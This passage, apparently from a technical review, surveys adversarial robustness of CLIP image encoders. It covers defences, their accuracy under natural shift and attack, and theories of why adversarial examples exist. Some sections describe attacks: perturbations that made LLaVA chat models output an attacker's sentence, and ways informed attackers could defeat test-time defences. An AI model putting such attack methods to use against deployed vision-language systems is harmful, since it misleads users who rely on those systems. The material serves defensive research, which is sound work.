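Here $f_0$ is the original encoder, whose weights never change, and $f_\theta$ starts as a copy of it. The attack moves the copy's embedding as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of the clean photograph, and training moves it back. If the loss reached zero for a photograph, every system built on the original encoder would give the same output as it did for the clean photograph, whether or not someone had perturbed it. A developer can therefore put a FARE encoder into a chat model without retraining the rest.

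In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues trained ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start, using CLIP's contrastive loss. The attack changes the images in a batch so that they match the wrong captions, and the model learns to match them to the right ones. To limit computation, they began with images of 112 by 112 pixels and two-step attacks for 5.12 billion training examples, then used larger images and longer attacks for another 640 million. The perturbation budget was 4/255 at first and 8/255 in the last stage.

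### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under white-box attacks of up to 4/255. The number after TeCoA and FARE is the budget used in training. Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images per test set, so sampling error can shift an attacked score by up to about three points.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
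|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 75.5 / – | 69.8 / – | 70.8 / – | 87.8 / – | 68.9 / – | 59.6 / – |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 / 35.7 | 70.5 / 22.7 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 80.1 / 36.7 | 47.6 / 9.7 | 58.4 / 32.6 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 / 17.4 | 67.3 / 10.7 | 40.6 / 1.2 | 85.5 / 25.9 | 53.4 / 4.7 | 59.7 / 22.3 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 64.1 / 30.6 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 54.2 / 34.3 |
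| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 62.2 / 23.3 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 56.7 / 30.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 66.7 / 49.4 | 46.1 / 21.6 | 91.3 / 81.5 | 63.3 / 42.9 | 68.3 / 57.4 |

The dashes mark a model that they didn't attack. The same attacks reduced its higher-resolution sibling to 0% on all six sets.

TeCoA and FARE lose far more accuracy on some shifts than on others. The lighter TeCoA model loses 38 points on ImageNet-A and 21 on ObjectNet, but only 8 on ImageNet-R and 1 on sketches. This may be because adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to fine detail. Sketches have little fine detail, while a small object in a cluttered photograph may be hard to recognise without it.

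Raw accuracy on ImageNet-V2 does not show the full loss of effective robustness. The original model scores 6.2 points above what its ImageNet accuracy predicts on the trend line of Recht and colleagues. The lighter TeCoA model is slightly more accurate than the original on both test sets, but it is only 1.8 points above the line, so it has lost most of the original's effective robustness. FARE keeps more, with its lighter version 4.8 points above the line.

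ΔCLIP is the exception. It is more accurate on renditions than OpenAI's model, and still scores 81.5% under attack. On a dataset of car models, it scores 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% on attacked ones, while the stronger FARE model falls from 63.8% to 12.7%. But ΔCLIP does badly on satellite images, scoring 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% on attacked ones, compared with 62.6% on clean images for OpenAI's model.

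### How much of the loss comes from ImageNet?

CLIP already loses some robustness to natural shift when it is adapted to ImageNet in the ordinary way, so the attacks used in adversarial training may not cause all of the loss. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet because its images are less varied than CLIP's original training data.

Their table shows that this can't be the whole explanation. When the perturbation budget in training doubles from 2/255 to 4/255, the ImageNet images stay the same, yet TeCoA loses another 13 points on ImageNet-A and FARE another 17. Labels aren't the whole explanation either, because FARE doesn't use them and still loses 30 points on ImageNet-A at the smaller budget.

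Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. They trained one version on clean images and another with TeCoA at 1/255. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested the original ViT-B/32 on 13 of the same test datasets, including food, flowers, cars and scenes. Average accuracy on these 13 is 65.6% for the original model, 53.7% for the version fine-tuned on clean images and 42.6% for the TeCoA version. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore produces about half of the loss seen with TeCoA.

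That share is only a rough guide because the figures come from two teams, Tiny-ImageNet is narrower than ImageNet, and the 13 datasets test other tasks rather than shifted versions of ImageNet.

Xing and colleagues provide a more direct comparison on the shifted sets. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's contrastive training on attacked images from one million image-text pairs from the web, with extra terms that keep the outputs close to the original model's. They compare it with PMG-AFT, a 2024 method that adds a similar term to TeCoA and trains on 1.2 million ImageNet images. Both methods train on attacks of size 1/255. The table shows accuracy on clean images.

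| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 65.1% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet | 61.7% | 59.9% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 21.5% |
| AdvFLYP, trained on web pairs | 52.4% | 60.4% | 13.3% | 37.1% | 22.4% |

Training on web images instead of ImageNet reduced the loss by only one point out of 17 on ImageNet-A and one out of 12 on ObjectNet, which suggests that ImageNet's images were not the main problem. The choice of data mainly affected results on ImageNet itself, where PMG-AFT gained two points and AdvFLYP lost seven.

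This makes the answer depend on the measure. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the four shifted sets is 17.9 points for the original model, 29.1 for PMG-AFT and 19.1 for AdvFLYP. By this measure, AdvFLYP's use of web data preserves nearly all of CLIP's robustness. However, its gap is small because it is worse on ImageNet. It is not much better than PMG-AFT on sketches or odd viewpoints, and the two defences lose almost the same amount of accuracy on such pictures.

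The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the same web pairs without attacks. A million pairs is also tiny compared with CLIP's original training set, and brief training on any small dataset may make an encoder forget some of what it learned earlier.

### Early layers and late layers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the two effects inside the network. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder with those of a FARE encoder, one by one from the input onwards. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, replacing only the layer that first processes the pixels raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the next part, the first attention module, raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers contributed little. These scores are higher than FARE usually gets on similar photographs, so the order of the gains is more informative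 than their size.

The replaced input layer works somewhat like a blur, responding more strongly to broad shapes and less to fine patterns, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. The first attention module's output also becomes almost independent of the image. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in the FARE encoder and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

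On ImageNet, which FARE was trained on, replacing the early layers improved robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy. On flower photographs, which it wasn't trained on, replacing more of the later layers reduced both. The changes to the early layers seem to trade clean accuracy for robustness, while the changes to the later layers look more like overfitting to ImageNet. This fits the mixed results above, although the flower experiment doesn't show what happens on sketches or ObjectNet.

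If this is right, a defence should not change the later layers. Nie and colleagues' method, R-Adapt, keeps all the original weights, blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed signal to the first attention module. They can compute the signal from a white image without any training, take it from a robust model, or optimise it on 2,000 attacked images. R-Adapt's clean accuracy was 10.8% higher and its robust accuracy 4.4% higher than those of FARE, averaged over 16 classification datasets, although FARE was trained on 640 times as many images.

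### What ΔCLIP can and can't settle

ΔCLIP combines good accuracy on sketches and renditions with substantial resistance to attacks, but too much else changed to tell how much adversarial training reduces accuracy under natural shift. Its encoder is a ViT-H, larger than the ViT-L in the other rows. It was trained on DataComp-1B instead of OpenAI's private data, with an equal mix of machine-written and original captions, and with an additional loss for generating captions.

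The effect of adversarial training is hard to isolate on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP scores 46.1%, far below OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (70.8%) but close to an ordinary OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M (46.5%). Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI's data tends to produce unusually good results on this set, so the gap with OpenAI's model may be partly due to data. But ΔCLIP's encoder is larger than OpenCLIP's and should normally do better, so its size may be masking a loss in accuracy from adversarial training. Measuring that loss would require training the same encoder on the same data and captions without attacks.

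### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training, and the protection weakens quickly as perturbations get larger. Xing and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, to test ViT-B/32 models trained with perturbations of up to 1/255. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
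|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

At 4/255, these models have little protection left. A claim that a CLIP model is "robust" therefore means little without the budget.

Protection also depends on the type of perturbation. X-Transfer tested its universal perturbations on FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255. When the change to each colour value was limited, the average relative loss of accuracy was 13.4% for FARE and 6.6% for TeCoA, compared with about 76% for undefended encoders. The losses rose to 58.3% for FARE and 27.0% for TeCoA when the limit was instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, which allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the picture changes little. X-Transfer's patch, whose size is unknown, caused losses of 96.2% and 95.8%.

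None of these perturbations used the defended encoders' own weights. White-box versions could only do more damage.

TeCoA has another limitation, because it computes its training attacks for only one wording, such as "A photo of a dog". Zhang and colleagues used attacks of this kind on photographs of six kinds of animal, and the similarity to that wording fell for every image. Similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of the images. That figure dropped to 28.6% with a method that also compares separate parts of the picture with the descriptions, and some images matched their class better after the attack than before it. Fort's perturbations had also worked less often for long descriptions.

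These percentages count falls in similarity, not wrong answers, so they don't show that longer descriptions protect CLIP. An attacker can simply include them. Zhang and colleagues' attack lowers the average similarity to K descriptions $t_k$ of the correct class:

$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_k\big)
$$

Their defence, SAFT, uses this attack in training. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, and SAFT keeps the five closest in meaning to the class name, which removes invented details such as a dog with wings. At 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% over 15 datasets, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method tested. FARE uses no descriptions, so it can't overfit to one wording, but it averaged only 17.9% in the same test.

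### Letters in the perturbations

An attacker can also try to make a chat model output a particular sentence. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this on versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, using six target sentences and ten photographs for each. For two versions, they also trained the chat model itself on attacked images. At 4/255, the version with OpenAI's encoder always produced the attacker's sentence, and the defended versions never did. The table shows the results at 16/255, with the caption score measured by CIDEr under attack.

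| LLaVA's encoder and training | Attacker's sentence produced | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 0.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔCLIP | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| ΔCLIP, chat training at 4/255 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| ΔCLIP, chat training at 8/255 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

The attack success rate alone can make a defence look better than it is, because a model that ignores the image will never repeat the attacker's sentence. Attacks succeed less often against TeCoA than against ΔCLIP here, but at 4/255, where neither model produced the sentence, TeCoA's captions scored 65.2 on average, compared with 121.1 for ΔCLIP's. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that TeCoA gains some of its resistance by relying less on the image.

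When the target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing.", an attack on the most heavily defended models unexpectedly produced patterns in some images that contained recognisable parts of the sentence. Like any other white-box attack, it only adjusted pixels to make the sentence more likely, and it wasn't designed to write text in the image.

A plausible explanation is that adversarial training had removed the easier routes. A perturbation for an ordinary CLIP encoder can use faint patterns that mean nothing to people. If the encoder no longer responds to those, the gradient has to point towards changes that are real evidence for the target, and for a model that reads, the best evidence for a sentence is the sentence itself. That would also explain the higher evidence scores for adversarially trained encoders in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*

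The pixel attack had thus become a typographic one. Wang, Xie and colleagues saw this in a few examples and didn't measure how often it happens. They suggest also training chat models on misleading text, which might prevent this attack but could make the models worse at reading.

### Counterattacks and attackers who know about them

Training changes the encoder once for every picture. A test-time defence leaves it alone and alters each picture before classifying it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* proposes to do this with an attack of its own. It starts from an observation about random noise n, measured by how far the noise moves an image's embedding:

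$$
\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}
$$

For attacked images, τ is unusually small when the noise is weak. The paper calls this "false stability" and suggests that the attack has trapped the image in a region of wrong answers. If τ is at least 0.2, the defence treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. Otherwise it takes two gradient steps, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, to move the embedding as far as possible from its current position. It then averages the noise and the results of the two steps, giving the second step's result 87% of the weight.

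The counterattack doesn't require the correct label. It relies on the chance that an image pushed out of the wrong region will land back in the right one. The method needs no training, and its developers report consistent gains on 16 datasets with little harm to accuracy on clean images. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends it by using several views of each image to guide the counterattack.

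These gains are hard to interpret unless the attacker also knows about the defence. The standard attack raises the loss of plain CLIP and stops before the counterattack begins, so a score against it measures only how well the method works against an uninformed attacker. An informed attacker would include the counterattack in the calculation and look for a picture that CLIP still misclassifies afterwards, averaging over several samples of the random noise. The attacker could also look for a picture that CLIP misclassifies with τ above 0.2, so that the counterattack never starts. The 2025 paper notes that informed attackers had already got round earlier test-time defences.

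Defences that change the weights also need testing against strong attacks. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced TGA-ZSR, which trains CLIP to attend to the same parts of an image with or without an attack. When Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, it kept 37.9% accuracy against a ten-step attack at 1/255, more than TeCoA or PMG-AFT. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.07%, while TeCoA still had 32.2%. A drop this large usually means the defence made the gradients less useful to the simpler attack without removing the model's errors.

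Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at the same budget. They trained it on Tiny-ImageNet, which may explain the difference. But in their results, TGA-ZSR's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is slightly higher under AutoAttack (49.0%) than under plain projected gradient descent (47.9%), although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. The conflict also matters for SAFT because it builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT's average under AutoAttack was 30.1%, down from 35.4%.

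### Newer recipes in 2026

Most new defences in 2026 still fine-tune on attacked images but change what the images should match. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* adds broader categories from ImageNet's hierarchy, so that an attacked image of a dog should still match "animal" as well as the breed. It reports an average gain in robustness of 6.4% over FARE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine FARE's target with full captions. Training makes each attacked image more similar to its own caption and less similar to the closest wrong caption in the batch. They report better results than earlier methods at 2/255 on classification, captioning and questions about images.

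In October, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposed a different limit on how far image embeddings may drift during fine-tuning. It derives the limit for each image from the responses of the original text encoder.

These methods can't be ranked by their reported gains because they differ in encoder, training data and attack. Among the results with stated scores, ΔCLIP's 60.0% on ImageNet at 4/255 still stands out. PMG-AFT scored 39.4% and AdvFLYP 31.2% at only 1/255, though both used a much smaller encoder and far less training.

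These defences all protect the image encoder, but an attacker may also be able to change the text, such as a search query. LEAF (*Robustness in Both Domains*, 2025) trains the text encoder to withstand small changes to its input. This wouldn't by itself stop a pixel attack on zero-shot classification, where the class descriptions stay fixed. When Xing and colleagues trained both encoders on attacked images, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.9%, compared with 37.7% when they trained only the image encoder, and clean accuracy was two points lower.

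## Does more or broader web data help against the worst case?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and can lower CLIP's accuracy on unusual photographs. Training on more varied web images would be simpler, but there is little sign that it helps against attacks as much as it helps with sketches. Web data adds pictures that people make and share, while an attacker can choose any picture within the budget. Because an image has so many colour values, that freedom makes the attacker very powerful.

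### How small changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has D = 150,528 values. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of these values, and that all the weights have the same size w but differ in sign. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight raises the score by Dwε. If coin tosses decide the directions instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √D · wε. The ratio between the two is

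$$
\frac{Dw\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D}\,w\varepsilon}=\sqrt{D}\approx 388
$$

In the earlier example, "dog" led "cat" by 0.06, and each colour step of a white-box attack narrowed the lead by 0.025. A random change of one step would typically move the lead by about 0.00006. The attacker needs three steps to change the answer, while a typical random change would need about 930, which is more than the 255 steps in a colour value's full range.

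Real models have uneven weights, which makes the ratio somewhat smaller. If only a tenth of the values counted, it would still be about 123.

### From mistakes in noise to the nearest error

The same arithmetic shows why mistakes on noisy images imply errors close to the original, as Ford and colleagues argued. Take a photograph at distance d from a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, and add Gaussian noise, which shifts every colour value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. In any single direction the noise has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has, so the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is

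$$
P(\text{error})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)
$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If 1% of the copies are wrong, d is 2.33σ. The copies themselves are much further from the photograph, at a typical distance of √D · σ, or 388σ.

The table shows that the boundary moves slowly as the model improves. The last column assumes equal weights and noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the colour range.

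| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary | Change needed per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 0.15 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 0.24 steps |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 0.39 steps |

Even if training data cut the errors in noise a hundredfold, the nearest error would be only 1.6 times as far away. To keep that error more than four colour steps away, the model would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10^800. CLIP is far from even the first row of the table, since its ViT-B/16 misclassified most of the noisy images in the RoZ benchmark.

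### What dimension can't explain

The derivation depends on the boundary being flat. Suppose instead that a model is right about every image inside a sphere around the photograph and wrong about every image outside it. With a radius of 389.6σ, the sphere leaves out 1% of the noisy copies, as before, but the nearest error is now 167 times as far away. A boundary can also curve the other way, with a small pocket of errors right beside the photograph that random noise almost never hits. Real boundaries curve, so the formula is only an approximation. Ford and colleagues found it roughly right for most images on the networks they tested, but that result doesn't follow from the number of colour values.

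Perturbations that fool networks generally don't fool people looking at the same pictures. Some networks also do much better than others with equally large images. ΔCLIP, which Wang, Xie and colleagues trained on attacked web images, receives 338,688 values per picture, more than twice as many as in the calculation above, and still classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly under attack at 4/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared chat models whose CLIP encoders differed in resolution, and on most tasks the higher-resolution version was more robust to the stronger attacks. With SigLIP encoders, the result depended on the task. If dimension were the main cause, higher resolution should have consistently reduced robustness.

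Changing the weights can also bring an encoder closer to human vision. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that after adversarial fine-tuning, CLIP and DINO, an encoder trained without captions, agreed more often with people about which of two pictures looks more like a third. High dimensionality gives an attacker many ways to perturb an image, but training determines how many of them cause errors.

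### What ordinary training leaves alone

A simple model shows why more data of the usual kind may not remove those errors. Let the score again be a weighted sum w · x. A training step changes the weights by

$$
\Delta w=-\eta\sum_i \ell'_i\,x_i
$$

where η is the step size, $x_i$ are the training images, and $\ell'_i$ measures how the loss for image i responds to its score. Each update is a weighted sum of training images. If u is a direction in which every training image has a component of zero, no update changes the model's sensitivity along u. Whatever sensitivity the random starting weights had there remains, and a billion more images without that component would leave it untouched. An attacker is free to move along u.

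Real training is less extreme. Many recipes slowly shrink all weights, and camera noise and file compression make photographs vary in every direction, though only slightly in most. In those directions, the ordinary loss can make the model more fragile. Suppose a faint pattern shifts colour values up by half a step in pictures with one kind of caption and down by half a step in the rest. The model has to give this weak signal a large weight to use it. An attacker can then reverse the signal completely by moving the values one step.

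More data can make weak, brittle patterns easier to learn. Two unrelated quantities measured on N images will show a chance correlation of around 1/√N. On ImageNet's 1.2 million images, that is about 0.0009, enough to hide a pattern whose true correlation with the label is 0.0003. On 400 million images, chance correlations are around 0.00005, so the same pattern stands out. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the label, CLIP may have learned brittle patterns that an ImageNet classifier couldn't.

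Broader data also has the opposite effect, because a pattern that comes from one camera or website stops being useful when pictures from elsewhere lack it. These are inferences from simple models, and we can't tell from them which effect is larger in CLIP. They do show that variety removes a brittle pattern only if some of the new images contradict it.

### Images that CLIP matches to almost anything

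Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of image space a model assigns to one class. For CLIP, they defined the class as all images whose similarity with a description is at least 0.6. This threshold is strict, since a photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 with a short description of a cat, and random noise scores about 0.25. They started from many images of random noise and adjusted the pixels of each until it reached the threshold.

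They then estimated how many dimensions these images occupy, using the participation ratio:

$$
d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}
$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along their j-th main direction. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 20.

The ratio was over 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A string of random letters gave about the same result as the descriptions, and all of CLIP's images looked like noise to people. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 3,450 dimensions for CLIP's images and about 45 for the photographs.

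Salvatore and colleagues call the difference "exponential misalignment" because the number of possible images grows exponentially with dimension. With two settings per dimension, 20 dimensions allow about a million combinations, while 135,000 allow a number with more than 40,000 digits. The researchers argue that a region this large must pass close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move a photograph of anything else into it.

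This predicts that more robust networks have smaller regions. In a test of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones did have lower-dimensional regions, and random images lay further from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for real photographs. In these networks, the procedure sometimes produced a recognisable dog, deer or horse, but only for the classes with the smallest regions.

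The correlation is convincing, but I doubt it identifies a cause. The procedure starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the finished images will still be almost as varied as the noise they came from, so the high dimension may largely be another measure of how close the errors are. The networks' training could also have changed both quantities. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because the threshold of 0.6 excludes typical photographs of the thing described.

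By the same measure, the region for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had over 130,000 dimensions. The thresholds differ, so we can't rank the two models, but there is no sign that training on 400 million image-text pairs shrank CLIP's region to anything like the size of the set of real photographs.

### Features that share the same space

Another explanation starts from the network's internal representation. Many interpretability researchers think of a feature, such as "has whiskers", as a direction in this space. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap, which they call superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

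$$
a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)
$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature i and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. On ordinary images it stays small because few features are active at once.

Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. A photograph that activates five of them at full strength will typically change the reading for "cat" by about 0.11. An attacker who shifts all 100 by 0.2, each in the direction that helps, changes it by 1.0, as much as a real cat would.

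Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. Attacks that used only gradients nearly matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they kept the dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell.

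Their results also suggest why attacks transfer between models. When the inputs were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Attacks could transfer between CLIP models for a similar reason if their web training data overlap or resemble each other.

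The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap thus explains much about attacks on very compressed networks, but Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that it is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

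Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that overlap may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their small networks, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Their intuition, which they don't prove, is that ordinary training limits the average interference on the images it sees, while adversarial training limits the worst interference an attacker can cause.

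Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap only indirectly in a real classifier, ResNet-18. They trained a second network to rebuild the classifier's internal signals from a few features at a time, and this worked better for adversarially trained versions. That is consistent with less overlap, but they couldn't change the overlap in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

If they are right, broad web data might even be a disadvantage for a model of fixed size. It adds concepts to store and makes each one rarer, and rarity led to more overlap in their small networks. A larger network would have more room. Neither study tested this on CLIP.

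### Thirty-six models and fixed distortions

The largest comparison of dataset sizes is *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. For most tests, they measured the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the images were altered. For ImageNet-R, which has no unaltered originals, they used the relative drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs of the same classes.

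Averaged over six kinds of test, the rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Across the whole range of datasets, the trend with data amounts to a fall from about 36% to 23%.

But these "attacks" are random changes of colour, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the noise and blur of ImageNet-C, and the renditions of ImageNet-R. Every model gets the same kinds of change, with no search for the one that reduces its accuracy most. The results therefore measure average error under several unusual conditions, not worst-case error. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks remain to be tested.

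The separate trends also overlap, because larger models tend to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold larger model lowered it by 12.5.

The 0.46 may be too low. Two MetaCLIP models share the ViT-L/14 architecture, but one was trained on 400 million pairs and the other on 2.5 billion. Their average success rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, which is close to the original estimate. The choice of data mattered at least as much. Two other ViT-L/14 models, each trained on about two billion pairs from different sources, had rates of 24.0% and 18.5%. On one of the hardest masks, the MetaCLIP model trained on more data did worse, with 72.7% against 69.0%.

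Adding data helped much more with ImageNet-R than with ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections already contain artistic renditions, while the distortions in ImageNet-C are usually absent from training data. Their explanation agrees with the experiments that removed drawings from CLIP's training data.

For models trained on web data, the fitted line reaches a success rate of zero at about 7.65 quadrillion images. This extrapolation is not a literal prediction, but it shows how slow the improvement is even on these easier tests.

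### The case that scale helps

Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work on images in which more unlabelled training data, deeper networks and wider networks improved adversarial robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which robustness rose with model size and the amount of synthetic data, then levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

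The CIFAR-10 result comes from adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked versions of each image, so each extra image also helps it learn to handle similar images nearby. The result shows that more data can improve a good defence. Ordinary CLIP training doesn't include attacked images, however many image-text pairs it uses.

Howe and colleagues found a similar division in language models, which they attacked by adding text to the prompt. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. On one task, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest, but on spam detection, one model did worse than another even though it had over 50 times as many parameters. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. Text attacks differ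 from pixel attacks, so this is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

Jia and colleagues tentatively credit SigLIP 2's good results to more varied training data, but their audit included no pixel attacks.

*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) makes the most direct claim in CLIP's favour, reporting that CLIP withstood attacks better than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained network. However, the comparison used an attack with a single gradient step, which is a weak test. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* reports that, at a perturbation limit of 1/255, the original CLIP model averaged 17.38% accuracy against ten gradient steps but 1.74% against the stronger AutoAttack. The 2023 paper also argues that keeping CLIP's weights secret would make it hard to attack, but the transfer attacks of 2026 succeeded against commercial models whose weights were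 secret.

### White-box tests across pretraining sets

A fairer test compares networks of the same architecture after training on different amounts of data. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) did this with ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images and 21,000 classes. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, from 41.3% to 59.8% on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training on ordinary ImageNet lowered accuracy to 14.1%. The study reports a trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness within an architecture, but it isn't uniform. On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L scored 59.4%, about six points more than the normally trained one.

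*Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison of pretrained networks, measured accuracy under natural shift and under a white-box attack of 20 gradient steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All the networks had trained on ImageNet's labels before the test, so these aren't zero-shot results.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels, ImageNet | 83.9 | 41.9 | 55.3 | 37.2 |
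| ConvNeXt-B | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 85.9 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 34.1 |
| ViT-B | Labels, ImageNet | 79.2 | 14.9 | 27.1 | 9.5 |
| ViT-B | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 84.5 | 43.2 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| ViT-B | CLIP, two billion LAION pairs | 85.2 | 46.6 | 47.9 | 28.4 |
| ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet without labels | 83.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3, ImageNet without labels | 82.9 | 32.6 | 55.4 | 39.5 |

For both architectures, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and slightly reduced accuracy under attack. A smaller transformer, ViT-S, also did worse under attack after training on the larger set, with accuracy at 1/255 falling from 21.2% to 16.5%.

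In the table, CLIP scores about 20 points higher than the supervised ViT-B at both budgets, which gives some support to the view that more web data helps. But MoCo v3 and DINO, two methods that learn by matching altered copies of the same picture, scored even higher after training on only ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The amount of web data therefore can't be the only reason for CLIP's lead over the supervised model, and may not be a reason at all.

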